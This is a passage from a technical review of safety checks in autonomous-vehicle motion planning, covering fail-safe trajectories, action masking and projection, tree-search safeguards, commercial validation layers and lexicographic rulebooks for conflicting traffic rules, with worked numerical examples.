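| 3 | Vehicle ahead at 15 m/s, three oncoming cars at 24 m/s | Pulls out at 1 s, drops back at 4 s, pulls out again at 9 s, returns at 14 s |
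| 4 | As in scenario 3, but the third oncoming car is slow and then accelerates | As in scenario 3 until 9 s, then drops back again, pulls out at 12 s, returns at 17 s |
| 5 | All traffic in the same direction, with a fast vehicle joining from a side road | Slows down, changes lanes after about 2 s, drops back when the fast vehicle appears |

In scenario 2, the vehicle braked from 26 m/s to a standstill within 3 s, an average deceleration of at least 8.7 m/s². This is emergency braking, even though the parked car was in view from the start.

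Only scenario 5 included a comparison between the constrained planner and another method, a published rule-based one designed for emergency avoidance. When the fast vehicle joined the road, the rule-based method stayed in the right lane and accelerated to open a gap. Its lowest TTC was 0.04 s, compared with 5 s for the constrained planner. The constrained planner's mean-square acceleration was also 16% lower, which means its typical acceleration was about 8% lower.

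A TTC of 0.04 s is practically a crash, so the difference in this run is large. However, this is only one run, and the two methods differ in far more than their constraints. As with the two-stage decision maker of Verbakel and colleagues, nobody tested the same planner with penalties instead of hard constraints.

On a laptop processor, the slowest decision took 0.4 s to compute with a horizon of five steps, 0.7 s with seven and 1 s with ten. Decisions are one second apart, so the slowest ten-step computation took all the available time. Even with seven steps, two cars approaching each other at a combined 50 m/s get 35 m closer during the slowest computation.

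### When an oncoming car accelerates

Step 2 of the proof fails if another vehicle behaves unexpectedly. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the oncoming lane at 26 m/s and must stay there for another 4 s, and an oncoming car is 150 m away at 4 m/s. At these speeds, the two close 120 m in 4 s, leaving a 30 m gap. If the oncoming car accelerates at 4 m/s², it covers an extra 32 m in that time, and the old plan ends in a head-on collision. The proof does not establish whether a different permitted plan exists.

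Scenario 4 tests this situation. The third oncoming car drives at 4 m/s for 10 s and then speeds up while the ego vehicle is overtaking. The planner found a new plan because there was still room to drop back behind the slower vehicle. This shows that replanning can handle an unexpected change, but recursive feasibility did not guarantee that it would. If the ego vehicle had been level with the slower vehicle and another car had closed the gap behind it, the ego vehicle might have been unable to return to its lane.

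The surprise was also probably milder than described. Wang and colleagues report that the oncoming car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² for 1.5 s and at 2 m/s² for 1 s, then drives at 24 m/s, but these accelerations only raise its speed from 4 to 8.25 m/s. At 24 m/s, it would have reached the 365 m mark by the time the ego vehicle returned to its lane. The ego vehicle was then ahead of the slower vehicle, which was at 355 m, so it would almost certainly have collided with the oncoming car. At 8.25 m/s, the oncoming car would still have been at 436 m, which fits the reported result.

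### One check a second at a closing speed of 50 m/s

The planner checks the ellipses once a second. In scenario 3, the ego vehicle starts at 25 m and the first oncoming car at 300 m. The table shows the distance between the two vehicles if the ego vehicle stays in the oncoming lane at 26 m/s.

| Time | Position of the oncoming car |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 75 m ahead |
| 5 s | 25 m ahead |
| 6 s | 25 m behind |

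The cars collide at 5.5 s, but at each check they are at least 25 m apart. The other two oncoming cars start 50 m and 100 m further back, so they too would meet the ego vehicle halfway between two checks. Replanning every second does not help, because at constant speeds each new plan checks the same moments.

An ellipse would have to extend more than 25 m in front of and behind the car to catch these collisions. But its size depends on the two vehicles, and for cars 4.5 m long, the smallest ellipse that covers every overlap extends about 6.4 m each way. At a closing speed of 50 m/s, the cars cross its full length in about a quarter of a second, so a check once a second would miss about three in four such crossings. The path planner works in steps of 0.25 s, but it looks only 0.75 s ahead, and the cars are 37.5 m apart 0.75 s before they collide.

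In the simulation, the ego vehicle turned back at 4 s, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the ellipse constraint. Either the ellipse was much longer than the cars, or another part of the program caused the decision. The vehicle still turned back late, when it was 1.5 s away from the oncoming car, assuming it had kept its speed until then.

The baseline policy's printed test for oncoming traffic has a similar problem. It subtracts one speed from the other, which gives a closing speed of 26 − 24 = 2 m/s instead of 26 + 24 = 50 m/s. With a time-to-collision threshold of 5 s, the test would pass the lane as clear until the oncoming car was 10 m away. The proof uses the correct closing speed, so this is probably a misprint.

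### Accepting a plan only if a safe way out continues from it

Fail-safe planning does not depend on predicting exactly what others will do. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Magdici and Althoff, 2016) describes a planner that plans for the most probable movements of other vehicles but always keeps ready an emergency manoeuvre that would bring its own vehicle safely to a stop. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) develops the idea further and reports tests on a real car.

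In one system, any planner may propose an intended trajectory. Set-based prediction then computes every place other road users could legally reach. The system looks for the *time to react*, the last moment on the intended trajectory from which the vehicle can still get to safety, and plans a fail-safe trajectory from there. If it succeeds, the vehicle may follow the intended trajectory up to that moment. Otherwise, the vehicle keeps to its previously verified plan, which ends with a fail-safe trajectory.

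In the highway scene, suppose the ego vehicle and the lorry can both brake at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle's brakes respond after 0.3 s. The lorry might brake at once and stop after 25 m, so the ego vehicle has 60 + 25 = 85 m in which to stop. Braking from 25 m/s takes 39 m, and the ego vehicle travels another 7.5 m before its brakes respond. That leaves 38.5 m, so it may hold its present speed for 1.5 s, as long as it has a verified plan to brake afterwards.

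If the lorry does not brake, the vehicle soon verifies a new plan with a later braking point. It can keep doing this for about 7.7 s, until the gap has shrunk to 21.6 m. Any plan that holds the speed longer would then fail verification, so the vehicle starts to brake.

The safety proof is by induction. The vehicle begins at a standstill, where its fallback is to stay put. In each later cycle, it either adopts a newly verified plan or keeps the previous one. The previous plan remains safe because the check covered every legal movement of the other vehicles, not just the most likely one. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, points out that this gives recursive feasibility without computing the largest possible safe set.

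A stored fallback also protects the vehicle when the solver fails. In the method of Wang and colleagues, a permitted plan may exist, but the solver still has to find it within the second. With a stored fallback, a solver that crashes or takes too long only causes the vehicle to brake earlier than necessary.

### Where a fail-safe trajectory has to end

A fail-safe trajectory is useful only if the vehicle can stay safe after it ends. In 2018, Pek and Althoff introduced *invariably safe sets*, which apply the viability kernel to traffic. Computing the full set is too slow, so they use a smaller one, computable in time proportional to the number of other road users. A state belongs to this smaller set if the vehicle could avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by braking or by swerving into the next lane, even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can.

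For braking, Pek and Althoff use the RSS distance but leave out the acceleration during the reaction time. They switch to a second formula when the vehicle ahead has weaker brakes, the case where Koopman and colleagues found that RSS can fail.

Swerving can take less room than stopping. A car that accelerates sideways at 8 m/s² takes 1.24 s to move over 3.5 m, including 0.3 s for the steering to respond. At 25 m/s, it travels 31 m in that time but needs 47 m to stop. The program tries braking first and plans a swerve only if braking would come too late and the next lane is free.

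The trajectory does not have to end at a standstill. Pek and Althoff plan 5 s ahead, and braking at 4 m/s² for that long slows a car by only 20 m/s, so a car travelling at 27.8 m/s on a country road would still be moving at 7.8 m/s. The plan passes if the car is then far enough from the vehicle ahead.

Pek and Althoff find such trajectories by planning movement along the road first and movement across it second. This makes each step a convex optimisation problem, which a solver can handle quickly and without getting stuck in a poor solution.

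### Tests on a track and in city traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series and report that the car remained safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the ordinary planner with a malicious one that set random speeds and swung the car from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car, which the malicious planner did not react to. After 7 s, the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car.

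In two other experiments, braking would have come too late. In one, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the shoulder. In the other, a foam pedestrian stood at the edge of the lane and the software assumed it would keep walking. The car swerved into the left lane at 12 m/s and then stopped. The highest sideways acceleration was 4.8 m/s². Verification took 13 to 26 ms in the three cases.

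Checking against everything that others might legally do could interrupt normal driving constantly. To measure this, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a person on a 17 km route near Munich and later checked whether their system would have approved the driver's inputs. They report the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6%) failed, adding up to roughly 23 s of about 23 minutes of driving.

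| Reason for the intervention | Failed checks | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Software did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver found no trajectory although one existed | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

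More than half of the interventions were unnecessary. Most of these happened because the software predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the ego vehicle's path even when those cars had to give way. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by 30%. A passenger might barely notice this, as Pek and Althoff suggest, but a driver following closely could notice it.

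The results provide little evidence of how rare collisions would be in traffic, because the track experiments used dummies and simulated vehicles, and a person drove the recorded route. The argument for safety again depends on the proof, which assumes that the sensors detect every road user as soon as it comes into view and that others obey the law. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the proven property *legal safety*, meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules.

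### Fallbacks in later planners

Later systems have built the fallback into different parts of the planner. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the vehicle chooses among behaviours, each of which must supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe trajectory. The system checks whether the car can physically follow the plan and whether the plan obeys the traffic rules. It also checks the fail-safe trajectory against the worst-case movements of other road users. If a behaviour fails or becomes too risky, the system can switch to the fail-safe trajectory.

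*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) combines a fallback with a pruned search tree, for roads where parked cars or buildings may hide other road users. The planner acts on a "hopeful" plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, wherever other road users may have moved by then. If the search finds no such plan, including when pruning has removed every action at the root, the vehicle follows the previous step's fallback.

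The guarantee requires a safe starting state and predicted areas that are at least as large as the true ones. In practice, the planner predicts only movements that traffic rules allow, so a hidden driver who runs a red light can appear outside the predicted areas. The stored fallback may then lead to a collision.

### When stopping is dangerous

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* notes that the safe state depends on the manoeuvre and that a full stop is sometimes the wrong choice. A car that stops halfway through an overtake is in the oncoming lane, and one that stops on a level crossing may be in the path of a train. The fallback in such places has to finish the manoeuvre or drop back, so the planner must check further into the future before starting the manoeuvre.

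Braking can also cause a rear-end crash. When the vehicle stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff leave the vehicles behind it out of the check, because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre may provoke a collision when others do not comply. In the earlier example of two cars 5 m apart at 25 m/s, the cars crash if the front one brakes hard. If it brakes at only 3 m/s² and the driver behind still brakes at 8 m/s² after 1 s, the gap shrinks by 2.4 m and the cars do not collide.

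A planner can avoid some hard braking by leaving the intended plan gradually. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, when a plan fails the safety check, the planner shifts the plan's acceleration towards that of the fallback until the adjusted plan passes. The vehicle carries out the full fallback only if no milder plan passes.

The designer can also make the fallback gentler, but the vehicle then has to keep more distance. In the highway scene, a fallback that brakes at 8 m/s² requires a gap of 22 m to the lorry. At 3 m/s², the required gap is 87 m, but the ego vehicle has only 60 m. Unless it can swerve, it would have no verified fallback, so it would need to slow down well before it got this close.

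## Checking the plan after another planner has made it

A planner proposes a plan, and a separate checker accepts it, replaces it or changes it just enough to make it pass. The checker needs only the proposed trajectory, not how the planner arrived at it. Pek and Althoff used the same safety check on an ordinary planner, a malicious one and the recorded inputs of a human driver. The design is attractive for learned planners because an engineer can test a neural network's output without understanding its weights.

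Masking tests the possible actions before the planner chooses one. This is easy with the six actions in the highway scene, but with continuous steering and acceleration there are infinitely many possible trajectories. Checking afterwards requires testing only the chosen plan, but if that plan is rejected, a substitute is needed.

### Replacement and projection

In *replacement*, the checker replaces a rejected action with one already known to be safe. Suppose the gap to the lorry in the highway scene has shrunk to 35.5 m. The ego vehicle still drives at 25 m/s and the lorry at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s² without delay. The lorry could stop within 25 m, so the ego vehicle must be able to stop within 60.5 m. The planner proposes holding its speed for another second. The vehicle would travel 25 m in that second and 39 m while braking, or 64 m in total, so the checker rejects the proposal.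 If the replacement is full braking, the vehicle slows to 17 m/s within a second.

In *projection*, the checker chooses the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

a_safe = the permitted a with the smallest |a − a_proposed|

If the vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² for the next second, it travels 24.5 m and then needs 36 m to stop. The total is exactly 60.5 m, so the checker changes the proposed acceleration from 0 to −1 m/s², and the vehicle slows to 24 m/s. A second later, it has to brake at about 1.2 m/s². Both methods satisfy the same rule, but projection is much easier for a driver following closely to react to.

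Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, which is simple for one acceleration but harder for a path that involves steering among several vehicles. The closest permitted action may also be a poor one. If the checker rejects pulling out in front of the faster car, the closest permitted path may take the ego vehicle to the edge of its lane and leave it there.

Masking avoids this problem because the planner ranks the permitted actions by its own values. Suppose a forbidden action has a value of 10, the closest permitted action has a value of 4, and another permitted action has a value of 8. Masking selects the action with value 8, projection selects the one with value 4, and replacement selects the fallback, whatever its value. The language-model system of Lin and colleagues gets the same result as masking but with fewer checks, because it stops at the first action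 on its ranked list that passes.

### Learned desires and an unlearned trajectory

In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that a penalty for accidents is too hard to learn from because accidents are rare, so they split the driving policy in two. In this early design, a neural network chooses preferences, called *desires*, instead of proposing a trajectory. An optimiser that involves no learning then turns the desires into a trajectory under hard constraints.

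One example is a double merge, where vehicles arrive from both sides and many need to cross to the other side. The desires consist of a target speed, a position across the road and a label for every other vehicle: give way to it, go before it, or keep clear of it. With seven possible positions and six other vehicles, there are 7 × 3^6 = 5,103 combinations for each target speed. The network therefore makes a series of smaller choices. It first chooses whether to change lanes. If so, it chooses whether to go ahead with the change, stay in the lane for now, or push in by aiming for the lane marking. It then chooses whether to change speed and labels the other vehicles one by one.

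The optimiser converts each desire into a cost. For a vehicle labelled "give way", the cost is

max(0, t_other − t_ego + 0.5)

where the two times are when each vehicle reaches the point where their paths cross. If the other vehicle gets there after 0.6 s and the ego vehicle after 0.8 s, the cost is 0.3. It falls to zero once the ego vehicle arrives at least half a second later. With the label "take way", the same trajectory would cost 0.7, because the ego vehicle should have arrived first.

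The optimiser adds these costs to those for speed and position and finds the lowest-cost trajectory that satisfies the hard constraints. Under these constraints, the vehicle must stay on the road and away from any point that another vehicle is predicted to occupy at about the same time. A badly chosen desire can therefore make the trajectory less useful, but the trajectory must still satisfy the hard constraints.

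The constraints cover only the planned trajectory, which in the example consists of ten points 0.1 s apart, or about one second of driving. At the 16 m/s that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume for the merge, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs two seconds to stop. A trajectory can therefore satisfy every constraint and still end outside the viability kernel, the set of states from which the car can remain safe. RSS, which the same researchers published a year later, adds a condition on stopping distances.

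They trained the network first on human driving and then in a simulator, where two groups of vehicles took turns learning, each while the other's policies stayed fixed. They present the result as a demonstration and say others cannot reproduce it because it used proprietary software. They give no collision rates.

### Overriding only when another action is clearly safer

A checker that assumes worst-case behavior from other drivers may intervene when the planner would have stayed safe without it. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search to estimate how safe the planner's future decisions would be.

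The search simulates traffic for 12 steps of 0.75 s, or 9 s in all. Its rollouts follow the existing driving policy, and a bonus makes the search evaluate this policy before trying braking or changing lanes. The vehicle receives a reward of 5 for each step without a crash and nothing afterwards. The safeguard takes over if

Q(other action) − Q(driving policy) > 1

It can do so only when the gap to the vehicle ahead is also shorter than the RSS distance.

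The safeguard compares estimated risks, so it does not enforce a hard constraint. With the discount factor of 0.95, a future without a crash has a value of about 46. If another action carries no risk, the safeguard allows a 2% chance of an immediate crash under the driving policy. It allows about 5% if the crash would come 4.5 s later, because fewer rewards would then be lost.

Cao and colleagues compared the tree search with safeguards based on RSS and on worst-case predictions. For each setting, they ran 15,000 highway simulations of up to 30 s among deliberately aggressive drivers, then reweighted the crashes to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. Each pair of figures gives the worst-case safeguard first and the tree search second.

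| Driving policy | Emergency actions | Collisions | Interventions per 1,000 km | Estimated collisions per million km in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | Braking (compared with RSS) | 61 / 54 | 92.6 / 58.3 | 8.0 / 4.8 |
| Car following | Braking and lane changes | 66 / 43 | 96.3 / 51.0 | 4.1 / 2.4 |
| Human-like, with lane changes | Braking and lane changes | 106 / 78 | 167.7 / 80.5 | 2.2 / 1.4 |

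The tree search intervened 37% to 52% less often than the other safeguard, and vehicles using it drove about 5% faster. The difference of seven collisions in the first row could be due to chance, but the differences in the other two rows are larger. Neither safeguard prevented every crash, partly because other vehicles could cut in suddenly and then brake hard. Every run used one of the two safeguards, so the experiment did not measure how many crashes the driving policies would have had alone.

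Even the better safeguard intervened about once every 12 to 20 km. That would be frequent on an ordinary motorway, but the simulated drivers aimed for gaps of only 0.3 to 0.5 s.

### Tree search on public roads

Tree search can also revise a learned plan. *MBAPPE* (Chekroun, Gilles and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to predict the paths of all vehicles, including the ego vehicle, then searches near the predicted ego path for a better one. In simulations based on recorded traffic, the search reduced the share of scenarios with collisions from 34% to 5% with one prediction network and from 6% to 3% with another. The search deducts 5 for hitting a car or pedestrian and adds up to 1 per step for progress, so it discourages collisions but doesn't forbid them.

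In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Motional, a self-driving car company, reversed the order by using tree search to propose trajectories and a neural network to choose among them. They tested the planner in Las Vegas and believe it was the first based on Monte Carlo tree search to drive on public roads.

The planner controls only the speed along the lane. Every half second, the search chooses one of five values of jerk, from −2 to 2 m/s³, over a horizon of 8 s. This gives 5^16, or about 150 billion, possible sequences, and the search samples a few hundred of them in 400 iterations. TreeIRL then collects 100 end points from the tree, starting with the most visited branches, instead of returning the best first action as an ordinary search would. A simple car-following model extends each one to the full 8 s. The neural network, trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving, then picks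 the trajectory that looks most human.

Generating the candidates took about 10 ms on a laptop. When Tomov and colleagues used a learned policy to run the rollouts and guide the search, it took 912 ms, far too long for a planner that has to run ten times a second.

The search penalises unsafe trajectories but does not remove them. After scaling, the collision penalty per step is one third of the squared difference in speed. The penalty for hitting the vehicle ahead at a relative speed of 5 m/s is 8.3, compared with 0.03 for driving 10 m/s below the speed limit. The search will therefore usually avoid branches with a crash, so few of the 100 candidates should contain one, but no later step removes those that do. In the network's training examples the correct choice never collided, but the network could still choose a colliding trajectory in an unfamiliar scene.

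Tomov and colleagues compared TreeIRL with three related planners. The first used the tree search alone. The second, DriveIRL, used the same kind of scoring network but took its candidates from a fixed list of target distances. The third, DriveIRL-Safe, was DriveIRL with a filter that removed candidates likely to cause a collision. The table gives collisions in 134 simulated scenes where another vehicle cut in at close range, followed by results from public roads.

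| Planner | Collisions in simulated cut-ins | Road distance | Distance per safety takeover | Distance per case of driving too slowly | Distance per uncomfortable event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 31% | 186 km | 12.4 km | none in 186 km | 2.3 km |
| DriveIRL | 34% | 103 km | 2.3 km | 9.4 km | 2.8 km |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 16% | 141 km | 10.9 km | 4.6 km | 1.7 km |
| TreeIRL | 19% | 432 km | 28.8 km | 216 km | 3.9 km |

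TreeIRL had slightly more collisions than DriveIRL-Safe in the simulated cut-ins but needed far fewer takeovers on the road. A takeover means that the safety driver considered the situation unsafe. Tomov and colleagues simulated the takeovers again and found that a substantial number would have ended without a collision if the driver had not intervened. TreeIRL still had one takeover every 28.8 km, even though it only had to follow its lane, so it was far from being able to drive unsupervised.

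### When the checker keeps rejecting the planner's proposals

DriveIRL and DriveIRL-Safe differ only in the filter, so comparing them shows the filter's effect. The filter halved collisions in the simulated cut-ins and increased the distance between takeovers nearly fivefold. But the car also drove too slowly twice as often, and uncomfortable events became more frequent.

Tomov and colleagues attribute this to the fixed list of candidates. In most scenes, most candidates accelerate or brake too much. After the filter removes the dangerous ones, there may be no comfortable trajectory left, and sometimes there is none at all. In their simulations, DriveIRL braked too late, while DriveIRL-Safe braked too early and too abruptly.

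Repeated rejections can also cause a car to alternate between braking and accelerating. In the replacement example, the car slows to 17 m/s, but its planner still targets 25 m/s, so the car accelerates until the checker rejects the plan again. At a junction, the car may not move at all. If the planner proposes an unsafe turn and the fallback is to wait, the next scene may look almost the same, and a deterministic planner will propose the same turn again.

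One remedy is to generate better proposals. TreeIRL searches for trajectories that suit the current scene, so its scoring network has many reasonable ones to choose from. A planner that searches an MDP can also respond to each rejection by deleting the rejected action at the root and taking the next best one. If the checker is fast enough, it can also prune actions deeper in the tree.

A learned planner can train with the checker switched on. In the design by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the optimiser and its constraints are part of the policy being trained, so the network learns from the driving that results after the optimiser has applied the constraints to its desires. When a checker corrects individual actions, the designer has to decide which action receives the reward. Suppose the planner proposes holding its speed, the checker brakes hard instead, and the reward is −2. If the learning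 program assigns the −2 to holding speed, the planner learns to propose something else. If the program assigns it only to braking, the planner learns nothing about its proposal and may repeat it.

Another difficulty with projection is that different proposals can earn the same reward. In the example with the lorry, proposed accelerations of 0, −0.5 and −1 m/s² all lead the vehicle to brake at 1 m/s², so the planner has no reason to prefer −1 m/s², which needs no correction. A small deduction from the reward, proportional to the size of the correction, makes that proposal score highest of the three.

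The designer can also adapt the checker to the planner, as Cao and colleagues did. That reduces unnecessary interventions, but the decision to intervene then depends on a prediction of the planner's behaviour. A check based on worst-case movements needs no such prediction and remains valid when an engineer updates the planner.

Delays between the planner and the module that checks its plans can cause hard braking even when every proposal is reasonable. Tomov and colleagues tested their tree search with Lab2Car, a module that converts a proposed trajectory into constraints and computes a drivable trajectory within them. Lab2Car typically took 60 ms, and up to 247 ms. The search ran faster and treated its previous commands as already carried out. They suspect that after several gentle braking commands in a row, the search planned as if the car were already braking harder and harder, so the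 latest plan included a sudden stop by the time Lab2Car processed it. Harsh braking occurred every 8 km with Lab2Car and every 15 km with a simpler, faster module. A planner whose proposals another module may alter should therefore start each new plan from the car's measured motion. DriveIRL does this, and it drove more smoothly with Lab2Car.

### Checkers around commercial planners

Several companies now describe a separate check on a learned driving system. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies trajectories from a generative model. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which the validation layer can use. A system that turned camera images directly into steering commands would give a checker much less information.

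Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the layer as testing every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acting as a backstop if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. However, Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer may therefore combine fixed limits with learned judgements, in which case a proof about the limits would not cover the learned part. Waymo does not explain how the two interact or what the car does after a plan is rejected.

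The published evidence is for the complete system. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes in three serious categories than for average human drivers in the same cities, based on more than 170 million miles (270 million km) without a human driver up to December 2025. This is far stronger evidence of safe driving than any experiment described so far, but it does not show how much the validation layer contributed. Measuring that contribution would require data on how often the layer rejected a plan and how many of the rejected plans would have led to a crash.

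Waymo presents the layer as essential. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". Waymo competes with Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which Axios says rely more heavily on end-to-end networks. Waymo has not published the comparison behind its conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was.

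The chip maker NVIDIA uses a similar arrangement in DRIVE AV, its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end network does the main driving, and a classical safety stack runs in parallel to provide "redundancy and safety guardrails". A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief for its Halos safety system shows a modular stack of perception, prediction and planning alongside a "Validated E2E Plan", which suggests that the classical software checks the network's plan before the car follows it. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar design for robotaxis, with "independent safety checks" alongside the company's Alpamayo driving model. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, chief executive Jensen Huang listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as a separate part of the full system.

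None of these descriptions includes an override rate. NVIDIA links the two-part architecture to the CLA's top award from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, but the award is for the car as a whole. DRIVE AV in the CLA is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must supervise it and can correct mistakes that both the network and the safety stack miss. A low crash rate in these cars would therefore not show that the safety stack could replace the driver.

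## Ranking rules that cannot all be kept

Suppose a delivery van stops to unload for half an hour in the ego vehicle's lane, on a road with one lane in each direction and a solid centre line. Most people would wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and cross the line to get past. A planner with a hard constraint against crossing solid lines has to stay behind the van until it leaves.

None of the safeguards described so far prevents this deadlock. Waiting passes every safety check, so the permitted set is never empty and the fallback manoeuvre never starts. Recursive feasibility also holds, because a stationary vehicle can always wait another second. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a planner by Han and colleagues that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and removes every manoeuvre that would break them, which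 here would include the only way past the van.

Rules also conflict in moving traffic. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80 mph. Either keeping to the limit or keeping up with traffic can increase the risk of an accident.

Turning all the rules into penalties ends the deadlock, but the planner can then trade safety for time again. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision, 1 for each second of delay and 2 for each second over the line. Passing the van takes 4 s, and pulling out at once carries a 1% risk of a collision, so the expected penalty for pulling out at once is 0.01 × 10,000 + 4 × 2 = 108. If the next safe gap is a minute away, the penalty for waiting is 60 + 8 = 68, and the planner waits. If the gap is two minutes away, the penalty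 for waiting is 120 + 8 = 128, and the planner pulls out at once.

### The most important rule first

Lexicographic ordering avoids this trade. A lower-ranked rule counts only among options that are equal on all the higher-ranked ones, just as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter. Let c_i(x) measure how badly option x breaks rule i, with rule 1 the most important. Option x is better than option y if, for some rule i,

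c_i(x) < c_i(y), and c_j(x) = c_j(y) for every j < i

The table applies three rules to the van, with the most important on the left.

| Option | Collision | Stuck behind a stationary vehicle | Seconds over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass now, in front of an oncoming car | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Pass after the oncoming car has gone | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The collision rule eliminates passing now, no matter how long the car would have to wait. The rule against getting stuck then eliminates staying, which leaves passing after the oncoming car has gone. If the designer ranks the rule against crossing the line above the rule against getting stuck, the car stays where it is and the deadlock returns.

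The wording of the middle rule matters as much as its rank. If it were "arrive as early as possible", the planner would drive on the wrong side of the road to pass a cyclist and save a tenth of a second, because any gain on a higher-ranked rule outweighs any amount of line-crossing. The middle rule must therefore cover only vehicles blocking the road, and a general preference for arriving early belongs below the rule against crossing the line.

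### Rulebooks leave some priorities open

A designer may not want to rank every pair of rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy, presents a more flexible format called a *rulebook*. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it. The designer can rank one rule above another, rank them equally, or leave their order open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less.

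Suppose the van leaves just enough room to squeeze past within the lane. Censi and colleagues analyse a similar scene with four rules. Avoiding a blockage ranks highest and taking a short path ranks lowest. Keeping clear of obstacles and staying in lane rank in the middle, with neither above the other. Any way past the obstacle is therefore better than stopping behind it, and a short detour over the line is better than a long one, but the rulebook does not determine whether to squeeze past or cross the line.

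When a rulebook doesn't rank two conflicting rules, the vehicle still has to break one of them, so developers add priorities until the order is complete. In planning experiments for nuTonomy's research car, ranking lane keeping above clearance made the car pass close to a stationary vehicle, while the reverse ranking made it cross the line. Censi and colleagues proved that developers can add a priority, add a new rule at the very bottom, or merge rules of equal rank into one (for example, as a weighted sum) without reversing any preference the rulebook already contains.

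Rulebooks include the two simpler methods as special cases. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), giving all rules equal rank corresponds to a weighted sum, and a complete ranking gives lexicographic ordering.

### When tiny differences decide

Strict lexicographic ordering can bring back the deadlock when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the risk of a collision is 1 in 10 million while waiting behind the van and 3 in 10 million while passing it in a large gap. Waiting does better on the most important rule, so the planner waits regardless of the lower-ranked rules.

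Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a risk measure ρ, such as the average violation or the average over the worst outcomes, and a threshold τ. The planner compares options by

max(ρ − τ, 0)

With a threshold of 1 in a million, both options score zero on collisions, so the planner chooses between them using the rule against getting stuck. Above the threshold, it prefers the option with less risk, whatever the delay.

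Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, instead allow a limited loss compared with the best available action, which they call *slack*. Their MDP has several rewards in order of importance, each with its own action value Q_i. Starting with all actions, the planner keeps only those that are nearly the best for the first reward, then applies the same test to the second reward, and so on:

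A_(i+1)(s) = the actions a in A_i(s) with max Q_i(s, ·) − Q_i(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ_i

The factor 1 − γ limits the total discounted loss to δ_i, which is reached if every decision gives up the full (1 − γ)δ_i. With γ = 0.9 and a permitted increase in crash risk of 1 in 100,000, each decision may add 1 in a million. The undiscounted risk still adds up, as it does under a shield's limit on each step, and can reach 0.36% over an hour with one decision a second.

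Measuring slack from the best action also avoids circular preferences, which can arise when a planner compares options in pairs and treats risks that differ by less than a set amount as equal. Suppose that amount is 1 unit, and options A, B and C have risks of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and delays of 3, 2 and 1 minutes. B beats A and C beats B because of the shorter delays, but A beats C because of the lower risk. Wongpiromsarn proved that fixed thresholds cannot produce such a cycle either.

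Wray and colleagues let the order of the goals depend on the state. They planned routes on street maps of ten US cities for a car that could drive itself only on larger roads. The planner ranked travel time first when the driver was alert and fatigue avoidance first when the driver was tired, with 10 s of slack on travel time. In their example, it chose a direct route for the alert driver and a longer, automated one for the tired driver. They also proved that no fixed set of weights can reproduce some of these policies. In their counterexample, the first goal needs a weight of exactly one third in some states and exactly two thirds in others.

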